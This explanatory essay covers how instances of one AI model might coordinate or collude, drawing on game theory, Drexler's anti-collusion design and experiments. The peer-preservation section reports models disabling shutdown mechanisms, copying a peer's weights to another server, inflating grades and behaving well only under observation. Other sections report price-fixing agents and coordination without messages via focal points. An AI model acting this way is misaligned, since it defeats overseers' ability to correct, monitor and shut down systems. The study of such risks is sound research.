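# Whether instances of an AI would coordinate, and how networked and isolated AI differ as threats

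## One set of weights, many instances

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a piece of text that is usually a word or part of a word. During training, a computer adjusts a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. The weights determine how the model behaves. After training, the developer loads them onto chips in data centres and lets many people use the model at once. Each conversation or task has its own instance, or running copy of the model. All instances use the same weights, and a popular model has many thousands of instances running at any moment.

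Would such instances act together, and could people prevent it by isolating them from one another or from the outside world? These questions became practical in July 2026, with an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

An instance has only the weights and its context, which consists of the instructions it received, the user's messages, any documents, and whatever it has written so far. An agent is an instance that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. An agent repairing a program might spend hours reading the code, running tests, looking at the errors and trying again. A swarm is many agents that run at the same time and can affect one another, for example by editing the same files. Developers usually put agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to limit what they can reach. The sandbox is often a virtual machine,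 which is a simulated computer inside a real one.

Instances of one model share the same weights, and therefore everything the model learned in training. They often have the same opening instructions too, because a company that builds a product on the model puts the same prompt at the start of every conversation. They differ in context and task, and they do not share memory. Many are also short-lived and, according to *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), work on a single subtask without knowing its place in the larger job. Using a model does not change its weights, so what one instance finds out reaches the others only through a channel. A channel is anything that one instance can change and another can observe, such as a file of notes.

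*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, says that agents differ only in their context, their underlying model and their scaffolding, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools. Agents that match in all three behave very much alike, even when they have many options.

### How a data centre serves one model to many users

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) distinguishes a physical instance, the hardware running the model at a given time, from a virtual instance, the model as it takes part in one conversation. One chip processes many conversations in parallel, and one conversation may pass through several data centres, with the first reply computed in New York and the next in Texas. The word "copy" is therefore misleading, since it suggests a separate program on a separate machine. The virtual instance is the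 useful unit for questions about coordination, because information and goals belong to a conversation or task rather than to a chip.

Chips process many conversations together because this reduces how much data they have to move. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. The chips first process the whole input at once and store the results in a cache, a working record of that conversation. They then produce the answer one token at a time, and for every token they must read about 500 gigabytes of weights from memory again. Doing this for a single user would be very wasteful, so the rack applies each read to a whole batch of conversations, each with its own cache.

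By Epoch AI's theoretical figures, adding users raises the rack's total output until it is handling about 870 conversations with inputs of 8,000 tokens each. Past that point arithmetic is the bottleneck, and more users only slow everyone's answers. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the limit falls to about 130 conversations. Measurements also show many conversations sharing a chip. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, a set of tests from 2026, reports 1,779 tokens a second from each chip while every user receives 50 a second, or about 35 conversations per chip.

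Hundreds of instances may share one stored set of weights. Their caches stay separate, so running on the same chip does not in itself let one instance read another's conversation.

Instances also share storage. In one day in February 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek served two of its models from an average of about 227 machines with eight chips each. The models took in 608 billion tokens, and the service reused results already saved to disk for 56% of them, according to DeepSeek's figures in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Agents also need places to keep code, sources of software to install, and accounts and logins. Much of this runs on rented infrastructure. Cloud companies own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

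### How many instances one cluster can run

The computing power that trains a model can afterwards run it, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many instances that makes. Let N be the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D the number of tokens in its training data. Running the model takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Training takes about 6N, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each weight, at roughly twice the cost of the forward pass. The number of tokens the model could generate with its own training compute is then

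6ND / 2N = 3D.

Whatever its size, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens could generate 45 trillion with the same number of operations as its training took. At 10 tokens a second, one instance produces about 315 million tokens a year, so 45 trillion tokens amount to about 143,000 instance-years. If training took three months, the same cluster could generate those tokens in three months by running about 570,000 instances at once.

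Three months is realistic for a large training run. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to Lee's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025). Ten tokens a second is slow for a commercial service but close to the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates at 380 words a minute, or a little over 8 tokens a second.

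The weakest assumption is that chips work as efficiently when running a model as when training it. They usually do not, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. For running models, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 5 to 30% of their theoretical speed. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, uses 40% to convert AI companies' chips into operations, a reasonable figure for training. The calculation also leaves out the cost of reading. On DeepSeek's figures, once the saved results are set aside, only about 39% of the tokens that the chips had to process were output. Here is what happens to the total when one assumption changes and the rest stay as they were:

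| Assumption | Instances at once |
|---|---|
| Original calculation | 570,000 |
| Chips reach 5–30% of full speed when running, 40% in training | 71,000–430,000 |
| Input tokens count too, in DeepSeek's proportions | 220,000 |
| Each instance produces 35 tokens a second | 163,000 |

These corrections overlap (faster answers are one cause of low efficiency), so multiplying them would overstate the drop. Other factors raise the number. Developers often run models with less precise arithmetic than they used in training, which lets chips work faster. A company also has more chips than it used for any single training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's fleet was equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025.

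Published estimates for whole companies are mostly higher. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. A digital worker is the amount of computing needed to match one person's working day on tasks the model can do, so this is not a count of instances. The estimate is based on an output of about 19 trillion tokens a day, which would equal 22 million instances each producing 10 tokens a second for 24 hours. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances" of it, given the cluster sizes projected for about 2027.

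Dean forecast in April 2025 that the leading company would run 300,000 copies of a much larger model in early 2027, at 230 tokens a second each, on only 6% of its computing power. Running fewer copies would make each one faster. On a thousand of the chips Dean expected by then, a company could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350.

Hundreds of thousands of instances on one large cluster is therefore a sensible order of magnitude for short conversations, but it is probably too high for agents, because an agent that has worked for hours has a long context. Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6 with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

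### Coordination, collusion and correlated action

Many instances form a group only when they coordinate, meaning that they choose their actions based on what the others do or are expected to do. In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately set up coordination by giving each of 45 agents its own virtual machine, access to a shared forum and the same instruction to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw.

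Correlated action can look like coordination from outside, but the instances do the same thing because they are alike, without taking one another into account. When 30 agents in another of Anthropic's experiments started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them each created a separate line of work in the shared code and named it "mvp-game-loop", though nobody had proposed the name. Mistakes can repeat in the same way. *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, gives this as one reason for caution, because an error duplicated across conversations may be harder to correct.

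One can distinguish coordination from similar choices made independently by asking whether an instance would have acted differently if the others had. The agents that picked "mvp-game-loop" would presumably have picked it alone. But an agent that leaves a piece of code unexamined because a colleague on the forum has already covered it would otherwise have examined it. Records of what the agents did may not settle the matter, since both explanations can fit the same actions. Rerunning the experiment with one agent's behaviour changed gives better evidence.

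Collusion is coordination that the developers or users did not intend or had forbidden. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game as sellers with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could communicate privately, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

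Other papers define collusion more broadly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) treats it as undesirable cooperation, alongside miscoordination and conflict. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) similarly defines it as successful coordination with socially or legally undesirable results. Under these definitions, agents that fix prices because their owner told them to are colluding. They are not colluding if the term means acting against the wishes of developers and users, and the owner is then the one at fault. This narrower definition suits questions of control because it picks out the cases in which the people in charge did not get what they asked for. Askell and Carlsmith mean such cases when they ask Claude not to collude with other copies of itself in unsafe behaviour, which includes hiding from monitoring and resisting shutdown.

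### Isolation from the world and isolation from other instances

People who call an AI system "isolated" may mean that it cannot reach the outside world or that its instances cannot reach one another, and either can be true without the other. A hundred agents running in a sandbox with no internet connection but a shared folder can still divide up work, pass on discoveries or agree on a story. A thousand agents answering emails, each for a different customer, may have full internet access but no shared files or messages. Each can then affect the outside world but has no obvious way to find the others.

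The second arrangement is harder to maintain than it looks. Two agents that can read and post to the same public website can communicate through it, whether or not anyone intended that. Something similar happened in Anthropic's pricing game, where the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny after the experimenters removed every direct means of communication. They did this through a public board that listed what each was charging. Isolating instances therefore means checking every resource they share, and outside access makes that list very long.

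Correlated action doesn't require a communication channel, so it can occur under both kinds of isolation. Two agents with the same weights and instructions, sealed in separate sandboxes, may still give a file the same name or make the same mistake. If each also expects the other to pick the option that stands out, they may coordinate on it without communicating. Game theorists call such an option a focal point.

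## Reasons for instances to help one another, and reasons against

Two instances of one model have the same weights, but that alone doesn't give them a common interest. An instance's goals come largely from its context, and two instances can be given unrelated or conflicting tasks. An instance might still help another for any of four reasons. Both may want the same outcome. It may believe that the other will choose as it does, and so will help it if it helps. It may expect something in return. Or training may have left it with a habit of teamwork that appears whether or not helping benefits it.

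Different reasons for cooperating predict different behaviour. An instance that cooperates with its copy because the two are alike lacks that reason to cooperate with another company's model. A habit of teamwork could extend to any AI system and to people.

### Goals about the world and goals about oneself

Suppose two agents both want a hospital's patient records to be free of errors. Neither cares which of them finds an error, so an agent that has finished its own share has reason to help with the rest, without any promise or payment. It would even accept being shut down if that left fewer errors in the records.

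If two agents each have the goal "my task must pass", the words are the same, but "my" refers to a different task for each agent. If they share one test machine and the deadline is an hour away, each has a reason to keep the machine for itself. Identical weights may make the conflict worse, since both agents are likely to think of the same way to get the machine at the same time.

Developers influence an agent's goal. Scoring each agent on its own output rewards it for looking after its own task, while scoring a team on its joint result rewards helping. Users influence the goal too, and copies of one model have sabotaged each other's work when given conflicting orders. But in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, some agents put their own tasks at risk for the sake of others.

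If a system has a goal about itself, its behavior also depends on what it takes itself to be. An instance that identifies with the weights might sacrifice itself for other instances, because it loses very little as long as they keep running, while one that identifies with its conversation loses everything when the conversation ends. Current models have no settled view on this and often follow whatever the prompt suggests, so the same model could behave selfishly in one product and selflessly in another.

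### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Goals about oneself do not rule out cooperation. Take two agents that share a machine. Each can leave the other's job running (cooperate) or push it aside to speed up its own (defect). They choose at the same time and cannot talk. With the following payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Instance cooperates** | 3 each | Instance 0, copy 5 |
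| **Instance defects** | Instance 5, copy 0 | 1 each |

The instance gets more points by defecting whatever the copy does: 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. Yet both would prefer the 3 points each they get if both cooperate to the 1 point each they get if both defect. The dilemma arises only because each agent counts its own points. Two agents that cared about the total would each cooperate whatever they expected of the other, because the total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do.

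A selfish instance has one more thing to consider when it faces a copy, which is that the copy will probably reason as it does. Let p be the probability that the copy makes the same choice. An instance that cooperates gets 3 if the copy matches it and 0 otherwise. One that defects gets 1 if the copy matches it and 5 otherwise. The expected payoffs are

cooperate: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

defect: 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

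Cooperating is better when 3p > 5 − 4p, that is, when p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. At p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At p = 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6.

Philosophers disagree about whether this calculation is legitimate. Evidential decision theorists accept it because they think an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, and an instance's own cooperation is good news about what its copy is doing. Causal decision theorists think an agent should choose the act that brings about the best results. They reject the calculation because nothing the instance does now can change what a copy in another process decides. If the copy cooperates with probability q, which the instance cannot influence, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + 1(1 − q) = 4q + 1. Defecting is therefore better by q + 1, whatever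 q is.

Evidential theorists can point out that pairs of copies that cooperate get 3 each, while pairs that follow the causal argument get 1 each. Causal theorists answer that the cooperators were lucky in their partners and that each would have got 5 by defecting. The philosopher David Lewis took this view in "Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem" (1979). In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has already filled a box with money or left it empty, depending on what it expects a person to choose. Lewis argued that the other prisoner plays the part of the predictor, and that a rational agent ignores the prediction in both cases.

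Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, defended cooperation in *Scientific American* in 1983. He argued that if a problem looks the same to every player and has one rational answer, all rational players will reach that answer, so each can ask which answer would be best if everyone gave it. He called this superrationality. He tested it on 20 acquaintances with the payoffs in the table above, and each person made a single choice that counted against all the others. Six cooperated and 14 defected. The cooperators earned $15 each and the defectors $43, though all 20 would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated. The acquaintances evidently did not think alike enough for the argument to hold. Hofstadter's argument applies much better to instances of one model, because they run the same computation.

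Even so, p is easy to overestimate. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random. Suppose an instance knows that its model cooperates in 90% of games like this one and that chance alone decides which ones. Two such instances make the same choice 82% of the time, well above 5/7. But the copy cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever this instance does, so cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 4.6, and even evidential decision theory recommends defecting. The case for cooperating depends on how much an instance learns about its copy from its own choice, and it learns something only while it is unsure what the model tends to do.

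Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, avoids this problem. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. If both instances cooperate at the same rate r, each expects 1 + 3r − r² points, which rises from 1 when r = 0 to 3 when r = 1. Such an agent therefore always cooperates with an exact copy.

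Real instances are rarely exact copies because their contexts differ. An instance working for a buyer and one working for a seller have the same weights but face different problems, and the less their situations have in common, the less one's choice indicates about the other's. Similarity can also make instances do worse. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) uses the minority game, in which players choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. In a pilot with 11 agents, a single agent running the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a small and noisy advantage over agents running Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The advantage disappeared with two or three stronger agents, and when there were six, they did worse than the five weaker agents. The pilot covered one pair of models and at most three runs per setting, but the mechanism is simple, since agents that share a rule crowd onto the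 same side.

### Reciprocity and trained habits

Agents that meet repeatedly can cooperate without reasoning about whether they are copies of each other. Suppose two agents play the same dilemma repeatedly, with probability d of another round after each one. Each cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. Cooperating throughout gives an expected total payoff of 3/(1 − d). Defecting at once gives 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good when d is 1/2 or more, so even fairly short relationships can sustain cooperation.

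For this to work, an agent must recognise its partner and remember what the partner did, and many short-lived instances can do neither. An operator can also return a conversation to an earlier point, which erases any promise made after that point. Agents with a shared log or lasting accounts can recognise and remember partners more easily. If one instance receives help, another instance of the same model could even return it, provided that someone kept a record and the second instance had a reason to do so.

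Instances might also help one another out of trained habit, without calculating any future benefit. Developers train models to divide up large coding jobs, and an agent does well on such jobs if it shares what it knows and helps its teammates when they are stuck. This behavior may well carry over to settings where nobody asked for teamwork. Models also learn from a vast amount of human writing, in which people stand by colleagues who have treated them well. Such a habit does not require shared weights or a shared goal, and it may continue even when helping leaves the agent worse off.

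### Whether AI systems would be good at coordinating

Arguments about AI risk often assume that advanced systems would coordinate with one another better than people do. The opening post of *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, questions the four usual reasons for this assumption. The first is that AI systems could merge their utility functions, which score outcomes by how much an agent wants them, but it looks increasingly likely that AI systems will have no explicit utility function to merge. The second is that they could read each other's source code. The post compares this to people coordinating by studying each other's MRI scans, which contain the information but which nobody can interpret well enough. The third is that similar training would give them similar aims, but humans are even more alike in this way. The fourth is that one system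 could run a copy of another to see how it behaves, but building a convincing sandbox would be as hard for an AI as it is for people.

The simplest reply in the thread is that sufficiently intelligent systems will see that coordination gets them more of what they want, and will be clever enough to overcome the obstacles to it. But seeing the benefit of an agreement does not make the other party trustworthy. A more specific reply is that AI systems without utility functions could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs, an option humans lack, except perhaps in raising children together.

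Another participant asks what would happen if companies ran billions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann on servers around the world, and the copies decided that they ought to be in charge. The opening post's author doubts that they would decide anything collectively, because cooperating is not trivial "even with a near-copy of yourself", and expects that they would mostly end up working for whichever group of people had created them or worked with them most closely. This is the strongest argument against assuming that copies would act as a bloc. It relies on the copies having acquired different loyalties and information over months of separate work, so it applies less to thousands of instances that started an hour ago from the same prompt.

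AI systems might displace people even if they coordinate poorly among themselves. The Spanish conquistadors, for example, fought one another while they were conquering the Americas.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that people can prevent collusion by design. The argument appeared in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). To get reliable answers from systems that nobody trusts individually, Drexler would have several different systems propose solutions, others look for faults in those solutions, and humans choose with the help of competing advisers. A deceptive plan would succeed only if every critic that could expose it stayed silent. Drexler lists conditions that make this silence easier or harder to maintain, and the last column of the table below applies them to many instances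 of one model.

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Instances of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | Few | Many | Many |
| Effect of a defector | Part of the group is enough | One defector ruins the plan | Depends on the plan |
| Likeness | Shared history and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Same weights, often the same prompt |
| Communication | Free | A few limited channels | Depends on the services they share |
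| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Single and hard to observe | Repeated for long-running agents |
| Knowledge of the situation | Common to all | Not shared | Partly common, from training |

Drexler thinks the conditions that hinder collusion are practical as well as safe. Using several different systems improves answers anyway, as does using critics with opposed aims. A fixed model run on a series of separate problems has no history on which to build an understanding with others.

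Critics reply that a group of systems much cleverer than their designers would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain from it. Each could model how the others think and cooperate only with those likely to do the same. Giving them opposed aims may not be enough to stop this. For example, two rival systems might each assign a value of 1 to being in control, and 0 to either losing to the other or being shut down by humans. If humans are about to shut both down, the rivals do better to join forces and toss a coin for control afterwards, which is worth 0.5 to each. They would have nothing to trade only if one system's gain were exactly the other's loss in every possible outcome, and developers do not know how to give models aims that precise.

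Drexler, however, needs only one arrangement that prevents collusion, while the claim that collusion is inevitable has to hold for every arrangement. The critics have shown that AIs with opposed aims could still gain from a bargain, but not that they could reach one with few ways to communicate and no shared history.

A more practical objection is that Drexler's design uses many different specialised systems, whereas the industry has produced a few general models and runs the same ones in many roles. If an author, a critic and a monitor are all instances of one model, they have different prompts but the same blind spots, and perhaps the same inclination to protect one another. Adding instances doesn't help much either if a plan needs only some of them, because each new instance is another possible recruit. A company that wants the protection Drexler describes would have to pay for models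 with different training, at least for the critics.

### Games in which a model believes it faces itself

Experiments can show what current models do when they have a chance to help or collude. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a two-player public goods game to test whether it matters to a model that its opponent is itself. In each of 20 rounds, each player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6 and the players split it equally, so every point contributed returns 0.8 to each of them. Each player ends the round with 16 points if both contribute everything, and with 10 if both keep everything. If one contributes everything and the other nothing, the contributor ends with 8 and the other with 18. By the evidential calculation above, a player choosing between contributing everything and nothing should contribute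 if the probability that its opponent makes the same choice is above 5/8.

In some games the researchers told each model that it was playing "another AI agent", and in others that it was playing itself. In the two-player games the second claim was false, since GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The system prompt either told a model to put the common good first, told it to maximise its own points, or gave only the rules. Every combination ran for 100 games. The table gives the average change in points contributed per round when models were told they were playing themselves, for games in which both players had the same prompt.

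| Model | Common good, original wording | Common good, reworded | Own points, original wording | Own points, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

Under the original wording, selfish models contributed two to three points more when they believed they faced themselves, as the argument about copies predicts. But models instructed to serve the common good contributed less, which that argument does not explain. Long and Teplica suggest that these models were wary of an opponent as capable as themselves.

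The reworded version suggests that much of the effect came from the set-up. When the researchers stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name before every round, and stopped asking for reasons, the effects shrank and some reversed. The repetition had clearly affected at least one model. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 counted the reminders and read the seventh as emphasising competition. Because the researchers changed the wording, the reminders and the request for reasons together, it is unclear which mattered.

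In the last set of games, four real instances of one model played together, all with the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 with the common-good prompt now contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when it knew that it was playing itself. With the selfish prompt, Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 points more, while Llama 4 contributed less. The differences for GPT-4o were not significant. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones, but the games show that telling a model it is playing itself does not reliably make it more cooperative, and that the effect can change with small changes of wording.

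### Offers of a secret advantage

A model may be willing to collude even if it feels nothing for its copies. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in four-player games a private advantage and recorded whether they took it. In Liar's Bar, a card game, players lay cards face down and may lie about them, and the next player can challenge. In Cleanup, players collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans the river. An agent could accept either a secret channel for messages to one partner or a secret strategy hint for the pair. If it accepted, it chose a partner, who could also refuse. The standard offer explicitly described the tool as secret and unfair to the others, and agents could refuse without penalty.

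Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When the researchers described the same tools neutrally, without mentioning the unfairness, Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel in every trial and the hint in 49%, and Qwen accepted the channel in 58% and the hint in 90%. Acceptance also depended on wording in four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Conversely, an offer that raised ethical concerns cut acceptance to between 0 and 16% among the larger models.

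At least some models seem to have accepted to gain an advantage in the game. GPT-4.1 accepted the hint every time when its instructions told it to maximise points and survival, but only 14% of the time without those instructions. Without them, it still accepted the channel every time. All eight models with publicly available weights accepted or refused exactly as they had with the instructions, so the game itself, or the offer, was enough to prompt their choices.

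Similarity had no visible effect on which partners the models chose. GPT-4.1 chose Claude for 97% of the hints it accepted, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose GPT-4.1 for 99%. Claude refused every invitation, so most of GPT-4.1's alliances never took effect. Only 3% of its offers of the hint and 30% of its offers of the channel led to a working alliance.

Zeng and Rudzicz then watched four small models play with the tools. In Liar's Bar, partners with the secret channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score per game rose from 10 to 32 points. About three quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, the players outside the alliance almost stopped scoring.

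One can object that an agent playing a bluffing game has good reason to think secret alliances are part of the game, especially when the game's designer offers them, so it is doubtful that joining one is collusion in the narrow sense. The researchers tested part of this objection by removing the designer from the offer. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52%, but most of the other models that had accepted still did so almost every time. The finding about wording holds even if the objection is right, and it is a practical problem because anyone who wanted to draw agents into an alliance would describe it neutrally.

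### Protecting a peer from shutdown

In the most widely reported experiments, researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses, led by Dawn Song, studied what they call peer preservation, in which a model acts against its instructions to keep another AI system from being shut down (Kahn 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). They tested seven models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three Chinese models with public weights. Each model worked as a "critic" at a fictional company called OpenBrain, where it had to grade another agent or manage the files that held that agent's weights. Doing the job honestly would lead to the other agent's shutdown or deletion.

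No instruction mentioned saving the peer. The critic learned about the peer from company files, its own prompt or a memory summary, which included a record of how well the two had worked together. According to *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong, the record's trust score was 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. In one scenario the critic graded a loss-making company report that the peer depended on. In others it marked 20 of the peer's answers against a pass mark, or cleared files from a server that was about to close.

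All seven models protected peers at significant rates. Some raised their peers' grades, some disabled the shutdown mechanism, and some copied a peer's weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a good peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Some models graded honestly only when they thought humans were watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. Every model gave some protection even to bad peers, though much less than to good ones.

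Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when it knew of a peer, in 31% of trials compared with 1%. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were gone, the peer would "lose its partner".

The replication covered five of the models. Critics again favoured their peers, and favoured good peers most, but the size of the effect was not confirmed. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it ran Gemini 3 Flash again, possibly because Google had changed the model behind its service. The 99.7% figure therefore suggests that the behaviour can be very common, but it should not be treated as a fixed property of the model.

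Why the models do this is unknown, as Song told Kahn. The team's possible explanations include role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, safety training that makes models too reluctant to cause harm, and a real motive to preserve other systems. Role-play is a serious possibility, because a fictional AI company, a trusted colleague and a file about to be deleted make a familiar kind of story, and a model trained on stories may continue it. Song says the prompts avoided a common fault in such tests, which is to stress the importance of reaching a goal. Google DeepMind had found that models in similar tests almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves once that language was removed. The team also ran the file scenario in agent software that companies use, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights. The story was the same in that test, though, so the model could still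 have been role-playing.

The most informative result came when the replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade, and kept everything else the same. Across four models, the critics protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This counts against both loyalty among AI systems and reasoning about copies as explanations. It is equally consistent with role-play and with a general reluctance to harm a colleague.

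If the cause is a habit, it does not appear to come from the last stages of training. The replication tested three successive versions of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B. The total rate across the four forms of misconduct hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1, but copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. The earliest version had already been trained on examples of good answers, and the model before that stage could not use tools, so it is unclear whether the habit began at that stage or in the original training on text. The shift is bad for anyone who uses one model to check another, because later training reduced misconduct that leaves an obvious trace and increased misconduct that depends on not being watched.

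## How instances of one model find each other without messages

Two agents that both want to cooperate may be unable to arrange it, because each runs in its own sandbox and cannot message the other. To meet, they would have to guess the same place independently. People can do this fairly well. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes asking people around New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York City if they had not agreed on a place or time. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling also asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if their partner named the same side, and 36 of 42 said heads. Two people drawn at random from that group would match 75% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone had tossed a coin.

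Heads and the station are focal points, options that stand out even though the rules of these games do not favour them over the alternatives. Schelling called this quality prominence, and later writers call it salience. It depends on what the parties have in common. Trains from New Haven arrive at Grand Central, so the station was an obvious choice for these people but might not have been for visitors from elsewhere.

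People trying to match a partner's choice can use salience in several ways. They may choose the first option that comes to mind, choose the one they expect to come to their partner's mind, or look for a rule that singles out one option. Someone asked to name a positive number might think of 7 first, but 1 is a better choice for matching a partner because it is the smallest.

### Why the same options stand out to every copy

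With the same weights and the same prompt, two copies give essentially the same probability to every possible token, so they answer differently only when chance picks different tokens for each. If the model gives answer t with probability p(t), two copies that answer independently agree with probability

Σ p(t)²,

where the sum runs over all possible answers. A model that names Paris 80% of the time and Tokyo 20% of the time will agree with its copy in 68% of cases. A model that always gives its most probable answer will agree every time.

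Instances can agree in this way without trying to. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates this kind of agreement from deliberate matching. It put 12 open questions to 16 models and 301 people in the United States. Each question asked for any example of something, such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others had to match an unseen partner to earn a reward, and others had to give a different answer from their partner. The models read the same kind of instructions but received no money. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

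| Partners | Any valid answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies trying to match succeeded more than twice as often as people did, and they were not just repeating their usual answers. The models answered 1 only 6% of the time when any positive number would do, but 79% of the time when they had to match. The written reasoning of many models also mentioned what the other player would find obvious. The matching instructions told models to think thoroughly and the free-choice instructions did not, which could have biased the comparison. But when the researchers added the same instruction to the free-choice version, agreement between copies fell to 45%, so the effect of trying to match looks larger, if anything.

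The similarity that helps copies of a model choose the same answer without messages also makes it hard for them to choose different ones. Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time when trying to differ. Asking models to list 100 answers and then pick one at random cut agreement between copies to 12%, so they can differ, but they rarely use this method on their own.

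Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed agreement by only about two percentage points in either game. The models evidently do not need to know that they share weights to benefit from it, unlike selfish players in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Where people still do better

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, first posted January 2026) found a less one-sided result. The study used 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants either picked any answer, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to choose the same answer as the partner. More than 20 models answered the same questions, 90 times each, with the options in three random orders.

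The models agreed more than people did when simply picking an option. Their lead narrowed when the aim was to guess or match, because people did much better with a goal. The models stayed competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them on the Nottingham questions. On the Nottingham questions, people used several kinds of cue, including cultural ones, while the models mostly chose whichever option was central in some way.

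These models did worse than those of Ballestero and colleagues partly because the main comparison covered seven models from three families, and partly because the options were shuffled. Agreement rose substantially when the models came from one family. Shuffling meant that models could no longer coordinate by list position, a cue they tend to use. With more reasoning, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B often wrote longer and longer arguments and then chose the first option on the list, which differed between runs. Longer reasoning did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. A short prompt asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans worked much better, and the models then coordinated as well as people or better.

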